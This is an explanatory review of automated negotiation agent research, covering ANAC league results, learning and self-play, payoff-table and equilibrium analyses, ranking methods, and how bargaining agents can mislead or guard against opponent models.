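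In *Astrat3m*, Wang and Chen (2025) used a reinforcement-learning policy for the edge role and dynamic programming to plan deals as centre. The agent had the fourth-best edge score but finished seventh overall, because centre scores varied much more between agents.

The contest shows that learning can produce a winning agent, but RUFL did equally well with a search tree and a fitted curve. SAC Agent's success came from training only one part of a conventional design, as in RLBOA. It also led the qualifying round, according to ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025), while ProbaBot dropped from second in that round to eighth in the final.

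### When the opponents are new

A strategy with the best average over its training opponents may do badly if its real opponents are different. If only 20 per cent of the real opponents are Boulwares, the agent that learned to insist on A averages 0.18 instead of 0.30. More training on the same opponents would only make it more likely to insist on A.

The two tuning experiments show how much the test opponents matter. In the 2020 experiment, the best single strategy averaged 0.816 on the training set and 0.795 on the test set. In the 2022 experiment, the best single strategy fell further, from 0.815 to 0.742. The 2020 test opponents included five simple strategies and four agents from the 2015 and 2016 contests. In 2022, all the test opponents except the two MetaAgents came from the 2017 contest, a year later than any of the training opponents, which probably explains much of the larger drop.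 The ranking of strategies can also change between training and testing. The third strategy in the 2022 portfolio scored lower than the first in training (0.789 against 0.815) but higher on the test set (0.754 against 0.742).

Training a strategy against more kinds of opponents makes it less likely to meet an unfamiliar kind later, but can make it worse against opponents it already handled well, as the 2024 policy's results against the four simple agents show. A portfolio reduces this trade-off by using different strategies for different opponents, though it still has to select the right strategy for each opponent.

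Opponents may also adapt to the trained agent. Renting and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not check whether the agent still performs well or whether others are exploiting it. An opponent that knew the 2020 agent's acceptance rule could repeat one greedy demand and wait. Each offer would then match the recent average, so the agent would accept one soon after 92.5 per cent of the session had passed.

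### Training against copies

Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, removes the need to collect opponents. The opponent improves as the agent does, and the agent can practise for an unlimited number of sessions. Arslan and Aydoğan (2022) used self-play to train a bidding strategy with Soft Actor-Critic, and Jurševskis (2022), in *Training a Negotiating Agent through Self-Play*, investigated how well self-play works for negotiation.

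Bargaining has many equilibria, however, so two copies of an agent may learn a convention that other agents do not share. In the earlier game of demanding shares of a pie, agent A might train against itself until it always demands 0.7 as first player and 0.3 as second, while agent B learns to demand 0.4 and 0.6. Each averages 0.5 against its own copy over both roles. When A plays first against B, their demands total 1.3 and both get nothing. When B plays first, the demands total only 0.7, so part of the pie goes unused. Over both roles, A averages 0.15 and B averages 0.20.

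Renting and colleagues describe the agents from earlier self-tuning experiments as highly specialised, with unpredictable performance outside their training conditions. One alternative is to train a series of policies, each a best response to those before it, so that the agent practises against a growing variety of opponents. Li, Lanctot and colleagues did this in 2023, using the Nash bargaining solution as a guide, but only in fixed scenarios, as Renting and colleagues point out.

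## What the 2022 league showed about learning from opponents

Besides training for opponents in general before a tournament, an agent can learn about particular opponents during it, as ChargingBoul and DreamTeam109Agent did in the 2022 ANL. That league provides the most detailed evidence on whether this helps, because Renting reran it under several conditions and published the average result for every pair of agents.

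### How the league worked

The organisers first set this challenge in 2021, with little success. To stop agents from reusing what they had learned about a scenario, the organisers let them access their stored data only in separate learning phases. The rules were so complicated that only eight teams entered, and only two of the agents learned between sessions. The simpler 2022 rules, with unrestricted storage and no repeated scenarios, attracted 19 valid entries, 11 of which learned between sessions.

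A program randomly generated each scenario, including both sides' weights and value scores, with four to ten issues and roughly 200 to 10,000 possible deals. Each pair of agents met in 50 sessions of up to 60 seconds, and if a session failed, both agents scored 0. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2023), in *The 13th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition*, explain that all pairs negotiated in parallel and that each round began only after every session of the previous one had finished. All agents therefore had the same amount of experience at the start of each round.

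A random scenario can favour one side, so the organisers ran the tournament again with the utility functions swapped, after erasing all stored data. They repeated the whole procedure five times, for a total of 85,500 sessions. Renting repeated it 25 times for the later analysis, for a total of 427,500 sessions, or 2,500 for each pair.

### Two winners

The official contest and the rerun had different winners.

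| Agent | Official average | Average in rerun | Sessions with a deal, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTeam109Agent | 0.7247 | 0.721 | 94.5% |
| ChargingBoul | 0.7238 | 0.739 | 89.1% |
| SuperAgent | 0.7040 | 0.721 | 81.2% |
| CompromisingAgent | 0.6857 | 0.698 | 95.3% |
| RGAgent | 0.6819 | 0.707 | 88.6% |
| MiCRO | 0.627 | 0.640 | 70.9% |
| LuckyAgent2022 | 0.301 | 0.724 | 81.4% |

A bug in LuckyAgent2022's learning mechanism kept it from reaching a deal in two-thirds of its official sessions. Its designers fixed the bug for the rerun, where the agent came second. The fix also raised its opponents' average score against it from 0.250 to 0.593, enough to add 0.019 to a typical agent's overall average. ChargingBoul gained 0.015, while DreamTeam109Agent lost 0.004 and dropped to third.

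The repair may not explain the whole change, since the rerun also used new scenarios and the agents exchanged fewer offers. DreamTeam109Agent's sessions averaged 4,733 offers, down from 6,459, which can matter when the deadline is in real time.

The official gap between first and second place, 0.0009, was too small to mean much. Renting's standard errors for each pair imply a standard error of about 0.001 in an agent's overall average in the rerun. The official league ran a fifth as many sessions, so the standard error of its averages would have been nearly 0.003, three times the gap. ChargingBoul's lead of 0.015 in the rerun is much more reliable.

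DreamTeam109Agent also won the official prize for the highest combined utility of both sides. In the rerun, Agent007 led that category with 1.511, just ahead of AgentFish with 1.501. AgentFish reached a deal in 99.7 per cent of its sessions but averaged a utility of only 0.590, compared with 0.911 for its opponents. Across the league, 18.4 per cent of sessions failed.

### Erasing the agents' memory

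To find out how much the agents gained from experience, Renting reran the tournament and emptied every agent's storage after each session, so that agents met each opponent as if for the first time. The table shows the effect on the 11 agents that learned.

| Agent | Average utility with memory | Rank with memory | Rank without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.739 | 1 | 1 |
| LuckyAgent2022 | 0.724 | 2 | 4 |
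| DreamTeam109Agent | 0.721 | 3 | 17 |
| SuperAgent | 0.721 | 4 | 2 |
| CompromisingAgent | 0.698 | 6 | 6 |
| LearningAgent | 0.675 | 7 | 18 |
| AgentFO2 | 0.647 | 9 | 5 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 0.630 | 11 | 9 |
| PinarAgent | 0.628 | 12 | 13 |
| Tjaronchery10Agent | 0.589 | 17 | 19 |
| SmartAgent | 0.551 | 19 | 8 |

With memory, the top four agents were all learners. The learners averaged 0.666 and the other eight agents 0.623, and Renting concludes that learning agents clearly outperform the rest. But teams that built a learning mechanism may also have built better agents in other ways. Even without memory, the learners ranked better on average, at 9.3 against 11.0. Memory widened the gap to 8.3 against 12.4, so it helped the learners as a group.

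DreamTeam109Agent and LearningAgent gained the most from learning, rising 14 and 11 places, while the other nine learners lost 14 places between them. ChargingBoul came first with or without learning, so the league does not show that it won because of its method of classifying opponents.

DreamTeam109Agent's rise is partly due to its extreme starting point. Vikelman, Mastor and colleagues (2022), in *DreamTeam109 ANL2022 Agent Strategy*, explain that the agent records how many rounds before the deadline it should start to compromise with each opponent. This number starts at zero so that the agent can profit from opponents that would rather accept a bad deal than risk a breakdown. It rises only after sessions with that opponent have failed. If the agent forgets every session, the number stays at zero, and the agent repeats the mistake of not compromising in all 50 meetings with a stubborn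 opponent. With a fixed allowance of a few rounds, it might have finished well above 17th place without learning.

Renting acknowledges that some agents may have become dependent on their memory, and suggests that future contests also score agents on single sessions.

The test cannot explain SmartAgent's fall from eighth to last, because it erased every agent's memory at once. SmartAgent's own learning may have hurt its performance, or its opponents may have learned to resist it. Erasing one agent's memory at a time would separate the two effects.

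Fifty meetings may also be too few to judge a learning agent. In Renting's longer run of 1,000 rounds (342,000 sessions), the averages changed most before round 400, so the league stopped well before its agents' averages had stabilised. Small changes after round 400 still affected the ranking. AgentFO2 declined in that run, which is consistent with the memory test, where it ranked lower with memory than without it.

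### Reading the payoff table

An overall average doesn't show which opponents an agent does well against. The league never paired an agent with a copy of itself, so Renting ran another tournament that did and put the results for all 19 agents in one table. In the extract below, each number is the average utility of the agent on the left against the agent at the top.

| | ChargingBoul | SuperAgent | MiCRO | ProcrastinAgent | AgentFish |
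|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.809 | 0.684 | 0.764 | 0.490 | 0.943 |
| SuperAgent | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.547 | 0.966 |
| MiCRO | 0.822 | 0.657 | 0.820 | 0.104 | 0.875 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 0.683 | 0.688 | 0.085 | 0.377 | 1.000 |
| AgentFish | 0.540 | 0.509 | 0.715 | 0.389 | 0.772 |

For example, MiCRO gets 0.822 against ChargingBoul, and ChargingBoul gets 0.764 in the same sessions. Against a copy of itself, MiCRO gets 0.820. These are excellent results, yet MiCRO came only tenth in both the official contest and the rerun. (Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues give its official place as ninth.)

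Much of the explanation is in the ProcrastinAgent column. When the two meet, MiCRO gets 0.104 and ProcrastinAgent gets 0.085, a combined 0.19. Across the league, sessions that ended in a deal gave the two sides a combined score of about 1.59, so probably only about one in eight sessions between MiCRO and ProcrastinAgent ended in a deal. SuperAgent gets 0.547 against ProcrastinAgent, the best result of all 19 agents.

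MiCRO makes a new offer only when its opponent does, so it stops conceding if the opponent repeats itself. SuperAgent can concede first. According to Zimmer and colleagues, late in the session it proposes the best offer it has received from the opponent. In the last 0.2 per cent of the time, about a tenth of a second, it also has an even chance of turning "friendly", which means accepting any deal worth more than 0.5 to it or making a generous offer of its own. Conceding first probably lets SuperAgent reach agreement in many sessions where MiCRO fails to.

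As de Jonge had warned, other agents scored more than MiCRO against weak opponents, but MiCRO lost more from failed sessions. SuperAgent earned slightly more than MiCRO against AgentFish, Agent007 and Agent4410, three agents that nearly always reach a deal and usually give most of the value away. These three opponents account for 0.011 of SuperAgent's 0.081 lead over MiCRO in overall average score. Another 0.053 comes from ProcrastinAgent, SmartAgent, BIUagent and Tjaronchery10Agent, with which MiCRO often failed to agree.

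When MiCRO did reach a deal, it earned 0.90 on average, more than ChargingBoul's 0.83. Making one last concession near the deadline might therefore have raised MiCRO's overall average considerably, although opponents could learn to wait for that concession.

### What it costs to give in

The table also helps settle whether an agent should yield to stubborn opponents. SmartAgent and ProcrastinAgent were the hardest bargainers in the league, averaging 0.96 in the sessions where they reached a deal. DreamTeam109Agent compromises with an opponent after failed sessions, while ChargingBoul tries to withhold late concessions from Hardliners.

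| Opponent | DreamTeam109Agent gets | Opponent gets | ChargingBoul gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartAgent | 0.445 | 0.921 | 0.427 | 0.556 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 0.435 | 0.916 | 0.490 | 0.683 |

DreamTeam109Agent averaged 0.440 against the two opponents and ChargingBoul averaged 0.459, so yielding brought no overall advantage. It gave the opponents about 0.30 more each time, which would help them in any ranking. The agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of yielding.

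The result also shows how an opponent could exploit DreamTeam109Agent's learning. SmartAgent came last in the rerun, but it earned more than any other agent against DreamTeam109Agent, the official winner.

### Two equilibria

Renting also looked for empirical Nash equilibria of the game in which two players each pick one of the 19 agents, as de Jonge had done with smaller sets. A pair of identical agents is an equilibrium if no other agent scores higher against that agent than it scores against itself.

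Only MiCRO and SuperAgent are the best choices against themselves. MiCRO scores 0.820 against itself, and the next best agent, ChargingBoul, scores 0.764 against it. SuperAgent scores 0.767 against itself, and the next best, DreamTeam109Agent, scores 0.744 against it. Both gaps are too large to be plausibly due to chance, even after correcting for comparing each agent with 18 alternatives. ChargingBoul comes close, scoring 0.809 against itself, but MiCRO scores 0.822 against it.

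Renting prefers the equilibrium with two MiCRO agents because it pays both players more, and suggests that learning may lose its advantage when no weak agents are left to exploit. But the other equilibrium consists of two learning agents, and players could easily end up there. If the opponent will use either MiCRO or SuperAgent, MiCRO is the better choice only when the opponent is more than 34 per cent likely to use it. At exactly 34 per cent, both choices have an expected payoff of 0.712, so there is a third equilibrium in which each player chooses MiCRO with that probability.

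The full table contains other routes to SuperAgent if two players take turns switching to the best reply to the other's current agent. If one starts with DreamTeam109Agent, the replies are, in order, SmartAgent, RGAgent, CompromisingAgent, ProcrastinAgent and SuperAgent, which is its own best reply. Of the 19 possible starting agents, 14 lead to SuperAgent and five to MiCRO.

This still does not prove that SuperAgent's learning matters among strong agents. SuperAgent came second in the tournament without memory, and the payoff table covers only sessions where agents had memory. A payoff table for that tournament would show whether the equilibrium also holds there.

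### The same analysis in 2011

The 2011 competition had already shown that a tournament's winner may be a poor choice once other players can change agents. HardHeaded won the final with a score of 0.749, ahead of Gahboninho with 0.740. Baarslag and colleagues then considered two players who could each choose any of the eight finalists, and found that for every pair of choices, at least one player would want to switch.

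Their best replies instead form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The best reply to Agent K is Gahboninho, which earns 0.744. The best reply to Gahboninho is Nice Tit-For-Tat, with 0.716, and the best reply to Nice Tit-For-Tat is Agent K, with 0.793. HardHeaded is not in the cycle. Gahboninho gets 0.713 against itself, and 0.004 more would have made it an equilibrium. Such a small difference across eight scenarios is weak evidence that one agent is stable and another is not.

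The researchers also considered tournaments of eight players, each free to use any finalist's strategy, which gives 6,435 possible line-ups. Starting from each line-up, they let one player at a time switch to the strategy that would most improve its score, and recorded where the process ended. The share of line-ups that lead to an end point is its basin of attraction. A strategy in an end point with a large basin is robust in the sense that players return to it from many starting line-ups.

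- From 37 per cent of the line-ups, the process ended with seven players using Gahboninho and one using Nice Tit-For-Tat.
- The other 63 per cent led to a repeating cycle of line-ups in which HardHeaded always had the highest score.

When players could choose only from the top three strategies, 92 per cent of the line-ups ended with everyone using Gahboninho. Baarslag and colleagues conclude that Gahboninho was the most robust agent, although it had finished second.

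HardHeaded's success depended on having an opponent it could exploit. In the Energy scenario, which had more than 390,000 possible deals and strongly opposed interests, two HardHeaded agents never agreed and both scored zero. Every line-up for that scenario led to one HardHeaded and seven Gahboninhos. The lone HardHeaded got the best score, but another player would have scored lower by switching to it.

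In the Grocery scenario, where a typical deal was far from the Pareto frontier, 54 per cent of the line-ups ended with everyone using IAMhaggler2011, the adaptive agent based on Gaussian processes. Tough agents did less well there because they often missed deals that were good for both sides.

In both years, the equilibrium analysis favoured agents other than the winners. It did not consistently favour agents without an opponent model, because Gahboninho, unlike MiCRO, tests how its opponent behaves.

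### Every agent wins somewhere

The 19 entrants can form 524,268 different groups of two or more agents. Renting calculated the ranking in each group from the results of the full tournament, which is valid as long as an agent's behaviour towards one opponent does not depend on which other agents are present. Every agent won some groups. ChargingBoul won about 179,000, or 68 per cent of those it belonged to, and GEAAgent won 50.

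Adding one agent to a tournament can change the order of the others, even if their behaviour stays the same. In a tournament of ChargingBoul, SuperAgent and MiCRO, without copies, MiCRO wins with an average of 0.740, ahead of ChargingBoul with 0.724 and SuperAgent with 0.712. If ProcrastinAgent joins, SuperAgent wins with 0.657, ChargingBoul comes second with 0.646, and MiCRO drops to third with 0.528.

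Removing the weaker agents also changes the ranking. When only the top ten agents from the rerun compete, SuperAgent wins with 0.780, ChargingBoul drops to fourth with 0.762, and MiCRO rises to fifth with 0.761. ANAC kept much the same format in 2023, with stored data and 50 sessions in new random scenarios, so MiCRO finished second that year mainly because it faced a different set of entrants.

### When interests conflict more

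The choice of scenarios affects the results as well. Renting measured the opposition between the two sides by taking the efficient deal that gives them the most equal utilities and calculating its distance from the ideal point, where both would get 1:

opposition = √((1 − u_A)² + (1 − u_B)²)

In the ultrasound scenario, this deal gives the clinic 0.65 and the supplier 0.60, so the opposition is 0.53. That would make the scenario one of the league's harder ones.

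| Opposition | Average utility | Average when a deal was made | Sessions with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 0.814 | 0.877 | 93% |
| 0.20 to 0.325 | 0.647 | 0.784 | 83% |
| Above 0.325 | 0.471 | 0.690 | 68% |

Some loss is unavoidable because a scenario with high opposition has no deal that is excellent for both sides. But if agents had still reached deals in 93 per cent of the hardest scenarios, at the same average value, they would have earned 0.64 instead of 0.47. Failed sessions therefore account for about half the difference between the easiest and hardest groups.

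DreamTeam109Agent came first in high-opposition scenarios and seventh in low-opposition ones. This fits its design, since learning to avoid breakdowns helps more where breakdowns are common. The same learning mechanism would have looked much less useful in a contest with easier scenarios.

Renting also measured distribution, the average distance between a possible deal and the nearest efficient one. Agents averaged 0.777 in scenarios with high distribution and 0.516 in scenarios with low distribution, even though high distribution should make an efficient deal harder to find. Renting's explanation is that widely scattered deals are more likely to include some that are very good for both sides. The experiment did not switch off the agents' preference models, so it cannot show how much those models contributed in these scenarios.

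Balance, the property that de Jonge thought made ANAC scenarios easy for MiCRO, had less effect. All agents did better in balanced scenarios, but their ranking hardly changed.

### How to rank the agents

Because results depend so much on the opponents and scenarios, researchers disagree about what a ranking should measure. ANAC usually ranks every agent by its average utility against all submitted agents. This method does not require predicting which agents people would use, but it weights every opponent equally, including agents that few people would use.

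Renting argues that this weakness also distorts research outside the competition. Researchers commonly collect strong agents, build a new one that beats them on average, and add it to the collection. Each addition changes the test but may not improve it, so the next winner may only be better suited to the new set of opponents. Contests that divide entrants into groups before a final have a similar problem, because an agent's chance of qualifying depends on its group. In a proposition accompanying the thesis, Renting states that tournaments based on average utility limit progress in the field.

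Equilibrium analysis is more favourable to MiCRO because it gives no weight to agents that nobody would choose. However, it assumes that players know the whole payoff table and choose rationally. Adding a new agent can remove an equilibrium, and when there are several, the analysis does not determine which one players will reach. In games such as chicken, an equilibrium may also give one side much more than the other. The analysis separates MiCRO and SuperAgent from the other 17 agents but does not rank those 17, so it gives no reason to prefer ChargingBoul to SmartAgent.

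Elo ratings, used in chess, give each player a number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. This works if strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C. But three of the 2022 agents form a cycle if the agent with the higher utility counts as the winner of a pairing. LearningAgent beats SuperAgent by 0.630 to 0.598, SuperAgent beats Tjaronchery10Agent by 0.534 to 0.501, and Tjaronchery10Agent beats LearningAgent by 0.504 to 0.452. Elo is also sensitive to copies of the same strategy, because each copy adds more results against one kind of opponent.

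A more basic problem with counting wins in negotiation is that an agent can win with a result that is terrible for both sides. MiCRO earned more than its opponent, on average, in all 18 of its pairings, so an Elo ranking based on those pairings would put it first. Yet one of those wins was by 0.104 to 0.085, against ProcrastinAgent. After the 2011 contest, Baarslag and colleagues considered counting wins and warned that it would encourage agents to harm themselves if that harmed their opponents more.

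Renting tried several other methods and was not satisfied with any of them:

- Nash averaging, which weights opponents by an equilibrium, works only for zero-sum games.
- α-rank, which simulates how strategies spread through a population, gave rankings that changed with the setting of its parameter α.
- Voting methods use only the order of the results and ignore their size.
- A method based on correlated equilibria came closest, but it assumes that agents can coordinate through a shared outside signal, which negotiators may not have.

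Renting doubts that a single best measure exists and recommends studying particular applications, such as scheduling meetings, where the task determines what counts as success. In such an application, a firm that knew which agents its trading partners used could weight each column of the payoff table by how often it expected to meet that agent, then choose the row with the highest average. For example, if half its partners used MiCRO and half used ProcrastinAgent, it should choose ChargingBoul, which would average 0.627, compared with 0.577 for SuperAgent and 0.462 for MiCRO.

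## Whether opponents can mislead a model

An agent that acts on an opponent model gives its opponents a reason to feed it false evidence. The 2026 league set this as its task. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) gives the example of Anna and Bart, who are dividing a basket of apples, bananas and cherries. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, and Bart's ranking is the reverse. If they bargain honestly, Anna takes the cherries, Bart takes the bananas, and they split the apples.

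Now suppose that Anna knows what Bart likes and pretends that bananas are her favourite too. She offers a "compromise" in which Bart gets all the bananas and she gets the apples and cherries. Each values their favourite fruit at 0.6, the second at 0.3 and the last at 0.1. The honest split gives both of them 0.75, while the compromise gives Anna 0.9 and Bart 0.6. If Bart thinks that Anna's tastes are the same as his, he will think her share is worth only 0.4 to her and believe he has the better deal.

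The trick depends on Anna knowing Bart's preferences. Without that knowledge, she could not tell which fruit to pretend to want.

### Planting a false belief

The ultrasound supplier can likewise mislead a clinic that uses a frequency model. The supplier's target is €24,000, one week and one year, which has a utility of 0.90 for the supplier and 0.40 for the clinic. Fast delivery lowers the supplier's utility by only 0.10, but if the clinic thinks the loss is much larger, it will see the target as a generous offer.

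The supplier therefore opens with its favourite deal (€24,000, six weeks and one year) and then alternates between two decoys. One is €22,000, six weeks and one year, and the other is €24,000, six weeks and three years. Price and warranty keep changing while delivery stays at six weeks. HardHeaded's model raises the weight of any issue that stays the same, so after nine offers its weights are 0.14 for price, 0.67 for delivery and 0.19 for warranty, while the true weights are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. When the supplier finally proposes its target, the model estimates the deal's value to the supplier at 0.46, about half the true value, so the deal looks to the clinic like a nearly even split.

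The supplier risks very little by making the false offers. All of them are worth 0.25 or less to the clinic, which gets 0.30 without a deal and so will refuse them. Even if the clinic accepted one, the supplier would get 0.70, more than the 0.60 it gets from the Nash solution. The main drawback is that the false offers use up nine turns, which matters only if the session is short.

Anna's position is riskier, because she has to ask for fruit she does not want. If she asks for the bananas and apples and Bart accepts, she gets 0.4. Asking for the bananas and cherries is safer, since she would get 0.7 if he accepted.

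### How the deception can backfire

A misled opponent may try to please the deceiver by offering terms the deceiver values less. Suppose the clinic wants its next offer to be worth 0.50 to itself and again has to choose between two deals: €20,000, six weeks and one year; or €24,000, one week and three years. After the decoys, its model estimates that the first is worth 0.78 to the supplier and the second 0.40, so the clinic offers the first. The true values are 0.40 and 0.60, so the supplier would have preferred the second.

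Whether deception helps therefore depends on how the deceived agent uses its model. It can help against an agent that uses the model to judge whether a deal is fair. For example, the agent in *ChargingBoul* checks late in the session that the best offer it has received is worth less than 0.6 to its opponent. If ChargingBoul played the clinic with HardHeaded's model, the supplier's target would pass this check because the model would put its value to the supplier at 0.46, whereas an accurate estimate would be 0.90.

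### How the 2026 league scored deception

The 2026 sessions had a known number of rounds. For a deal o, agent A's score was

(u_A(o) − r_A) / (max u_A − r_A) + τ(A) / (τ(A) + τ(B))

The first term is A's normalised advantage. It is 0 if A gets only its reservation value and 1 if A gets its best possible deal. The second term is A's share of one extra point, which the two agents divide according to how well each has modelled the other. The accuracy of A's model is

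τ(A) = (1 + d(û_B, u_B)) / 2

where û_B is A's estimate of B's utility function and d is the Kendall rank correlation. To calculate d, one takes every pair of deals and checks whether the estimate puts them in the right order for B. The result is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed, with an adjustment for ties (the "tau-b" version). Only the order counts, so an estimate can have the wrong numbers and still score perfectly.

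Suppose A's estimate of B's utilities has a correlation of 0.8 with the true values, and B's estimate of A's utilities has a correlation of 0.2. Then τ(A) is 0.9 and τ(B) is 0.6, so A gets 0.6 of the point and B gets 0.4. An agent can raise its share either by modelling its opponent better or by making itself harder to model.

The formula limits how much an agent can gain by deception. A random estimate has an expected correlation of about 0, which makes τ 0.5, so an agent with a random estimate still gets a third of the point against an opponent with a perfect model. If neither agent's estimate is worse than random, each gets between a third and two-thirds. If both agents start with a correlation of 0.8, an agent that lowers its opponent's to 0.2 gains only 0.1 points.

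An agent without an opponent model gets none of the point, and an opponent with almost any estimate then gets all of it. The original MiCRO would have lost this part of the score in every session, although it could have avoided that by reporting an estimate it never used.

Agents met the same opponents several times, but the rules banned them from saving anything between sessions. An agent that caught an opponent misleading it could not use that knowledge at their next meeting, so deception did not harm the opponent's reputation, though it might have under the 2022 rules.

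### Fooling the score and fooling the opponent

ANAC's *ANL 2026 League Tutorial* gave entrants three sample agents. Two used Agent Smith's frequency model. The supplier's decoys would mislead this model too, since it would give delivery a weight of 0.47 after the nine offers. The third agent assumed that the opponent's utility was the inverse of its own. The table compares HardHeaded's model with this assumption as ways for the clinic to estimate the supplier's preferences.

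| What the clinic's estimate is based on | Estimated value of the target to the supplier (true value 0.90) | Rank correlation | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's opening demand only | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| The five honest offers in the earlier example | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Nine false offers, then the target | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| The target, repeated from the start | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
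| No offers, only the inverse of the clinic's own utility | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The false offers halve the estimated value of the target but lower the correlation only moderately. The model still estimates the direction of the supplier's preference correctly on every issue, because the supplier opened with its favourite deal. Asking for the target from the start lowers the correlation more, because the model then treats fast delivery as something the supplier wants. But this does not make the target look like a concession, so the best offers for winning the extra point are not the best ones for winning a better deal.

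In this scenario, the deal matters much more to the supplier than its share of the point. If the supplier's own τ is 0.84, the false offers raise that share from 0.50 to 0.52, and repeating the target raises it to 0.54. Getting the target instead of the Nash solution raises the supplier's normalised advantage from 0.50 to 0.875.

The inverse assumption does as well as the frequency model did with honest offers, and offers cannot mislead it because it does not use them. It works here because the two sides want opposite things on every issue, but it would be wrong on any issue where they wanted the same thing.

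### The closing leaderboard

ANAC announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August 2026. The closing leaderboard on ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) comes from a practice tournament with 40 agents, eight scenarios and 25,600 sessions, not from the final. ChangAgent led with 5,154 points, and the organisers' default agent came last with 1,245. The official competition had 32 agents and did not include third-placed Snake, which had broken the naming rules.

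ANAC's *Tournament 19190 Results* gives the spread of each agent's scores.

| Agent | Rank | Average | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangAgent | 1 | 5,154 | 5,478 | 0 | 10,000 |
| AgentNexus_2.0 | 2 | 5,092 | 5,285 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Snake | 3 | 5,020 | 5,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| LIonel | 4 | 4,921 | 4,777 | 0 | 10,000 |
| DecepTor | 21 | 4,260 | 2,670 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Agent360 | 36 | 3,413 | 4,140 | −18,800 | 9,783 |
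| Default Agent | 40 | 1,245 | 488 | 0 | 5,000 |

ChangAgent's 62-point lead is too small to mean much. Its scores had a standard deviation of 2,077 over 1,280 sessions, so the standard error of its average alone is about 58. In nine practice tournaments late in the season, AgentNexus_2.0 came first six times and ChangAgent three times.

The figures fit the scoring formula if 10,000 stands for the maximum total of 2. An agent that reaches no deal but models its opponent as well as its opponent models it would then score 2,500. Most agents' lower quartiles are close to this number, and so is DecepTor's median, which suggests that about half of DecepTor's sessions ended with no deal or with hardly any gain. ChangAgent and AgentNexus_2.0 have medians above 5,000. Since an agent's share of the extra point is usually between one third and two thirds, they probably ranked where they did mostly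 because they reached profitable deals more often. However, the published scores are totals, so they don't show how much came from deception.

The default agent never scored above 5,000, the most an agent can get without a share of the extra point. Part of its deficit may therefore come from having no working opponent model, whether or not anyone tried to mislead it. Agent360 had a higher median than four agents in the top ten, but very low scores in a few sessions sharply lowered its average. An agent can score this badly if it has a high reservation value and accepts a bad deal. For example, if its reservation value is 0.8 and its best deal is worth 1, accepting a deal worth 0 gives it an advantage of −4.

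### Limiting the damage from a wrong model

Research on poker offers a more systematic way to use a model that may be false. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proposed the restricted Nash response in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). The agent assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts the agent most. It then computes an equilibrium of this modified game. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1.

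Suppose a model predicts that a rock-paper-scissors player will play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Trust in the model (p) | Restricted Nash response | Average if the model is right | Average in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
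| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle strategy earns two-thirds of the possible profit with a third of the maximum loss. Johanson and colleagues proved that no other strategy with the same worst case earns more against the modelled opponent. In their poker experiments, a small reduction in profit made the strategies much harder to exploit.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012) sets a stricter condition for repeated games, which is that the agent must never expect to earn less over the whole series than an equilibrium strategy guarantees. The agent can depart from equilibrium, but it may risk only the profit it has already gained from its opponent's mistakes. It must count expected profit rather than actual winnings, which may be due to luck.

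This rule protects the agent against an opponent that plays badly at first to give it a false model and then changes strategy. The opponent takes losses while setting the trap and can win back no more than it lost. In some games, the agent has nothing to risk. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy averages zero against a player who chooses each move equally often, so the opponent cannot make a mistake that loses on average against equilibrium play, and the agent can never safely depart from equilibrium.

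### Why these guarantees do not carry over to bargaining

Both methods rely on the zero-sum structure of poker. In a negotiation, the worst-case opponent refuses every offer, so every sensible strategy earns the agent its reservation value against that opponent. The restricted Nash response is therefore the best response to the model for any p above 0, and the method gives no protection.

A designer can avoid this by limiting the free opponent to plausible types. Suppose the possible deals are A and C, the model identifies the opponent as a Boulware, and the only alternative is a Hardliner. The agent should then insist on A if it trusts the model with a probability above 1/3, as before. But the guarantee covers only the types on the designer's list. If the free opponent maximises its own payoff, the problem of multiple equilibria returns.

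Safe exploitation has a similar difficulty. If both types accept C, an agent can count on 0.3 per session. Insisting on A in the first session would risk that 0.3 before the agent had gained anything, so a strictly safe agent would never try it, even though success would gain 30 over 50 sessions. If an opponent happened to give the agent 0.9 in one session, the agent would be 0.6 ahead and could safely insist on A twice. But many bargaining mistakes give the agent no surplus to risk. For example, an opponent that refuses a good deal until the deadline leaves both sides worse off.

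### Defences

Randomising its offers makes an agent only somewhat harder to model. Suppose the clinic picks at random from the seven deals worth at least 0.50 to it. Four have the lowest price, two the middle price and one the highest. Five have fast delivery, and four have the long warranty, so a frequency model would still rank the values correctly on every issue. Random choice also means that, of two deals equally good for the clinic, it sometimes offers the one that is worse for the supplier.

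To avoid being misled, an agent can give less weight to offers that carry no risk for the opponent. The supplier took no real risk with its nine false offers, because the clinic would never have accepted any of them. A model that excluded these offers would not undervalue the target, but it would also exclude the early offers of an honest Boulware opponent, which are just as unacceptable.

Slower updating helps against simple tricks. The repaired frequency model of Tunalı and colleagues changes its weights only when the mix of values shifts from one block of offers to the next. Alternating decoys produce the same mix in every block, so the weights stay equal. With its dampened value counts, the model would estimate the supplier's target at 0.89, which is almost exactly right. The supplier could still mislead it by shifting gradually on price and warranty while refusing to concede on delivery,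 but this would take more rounds.

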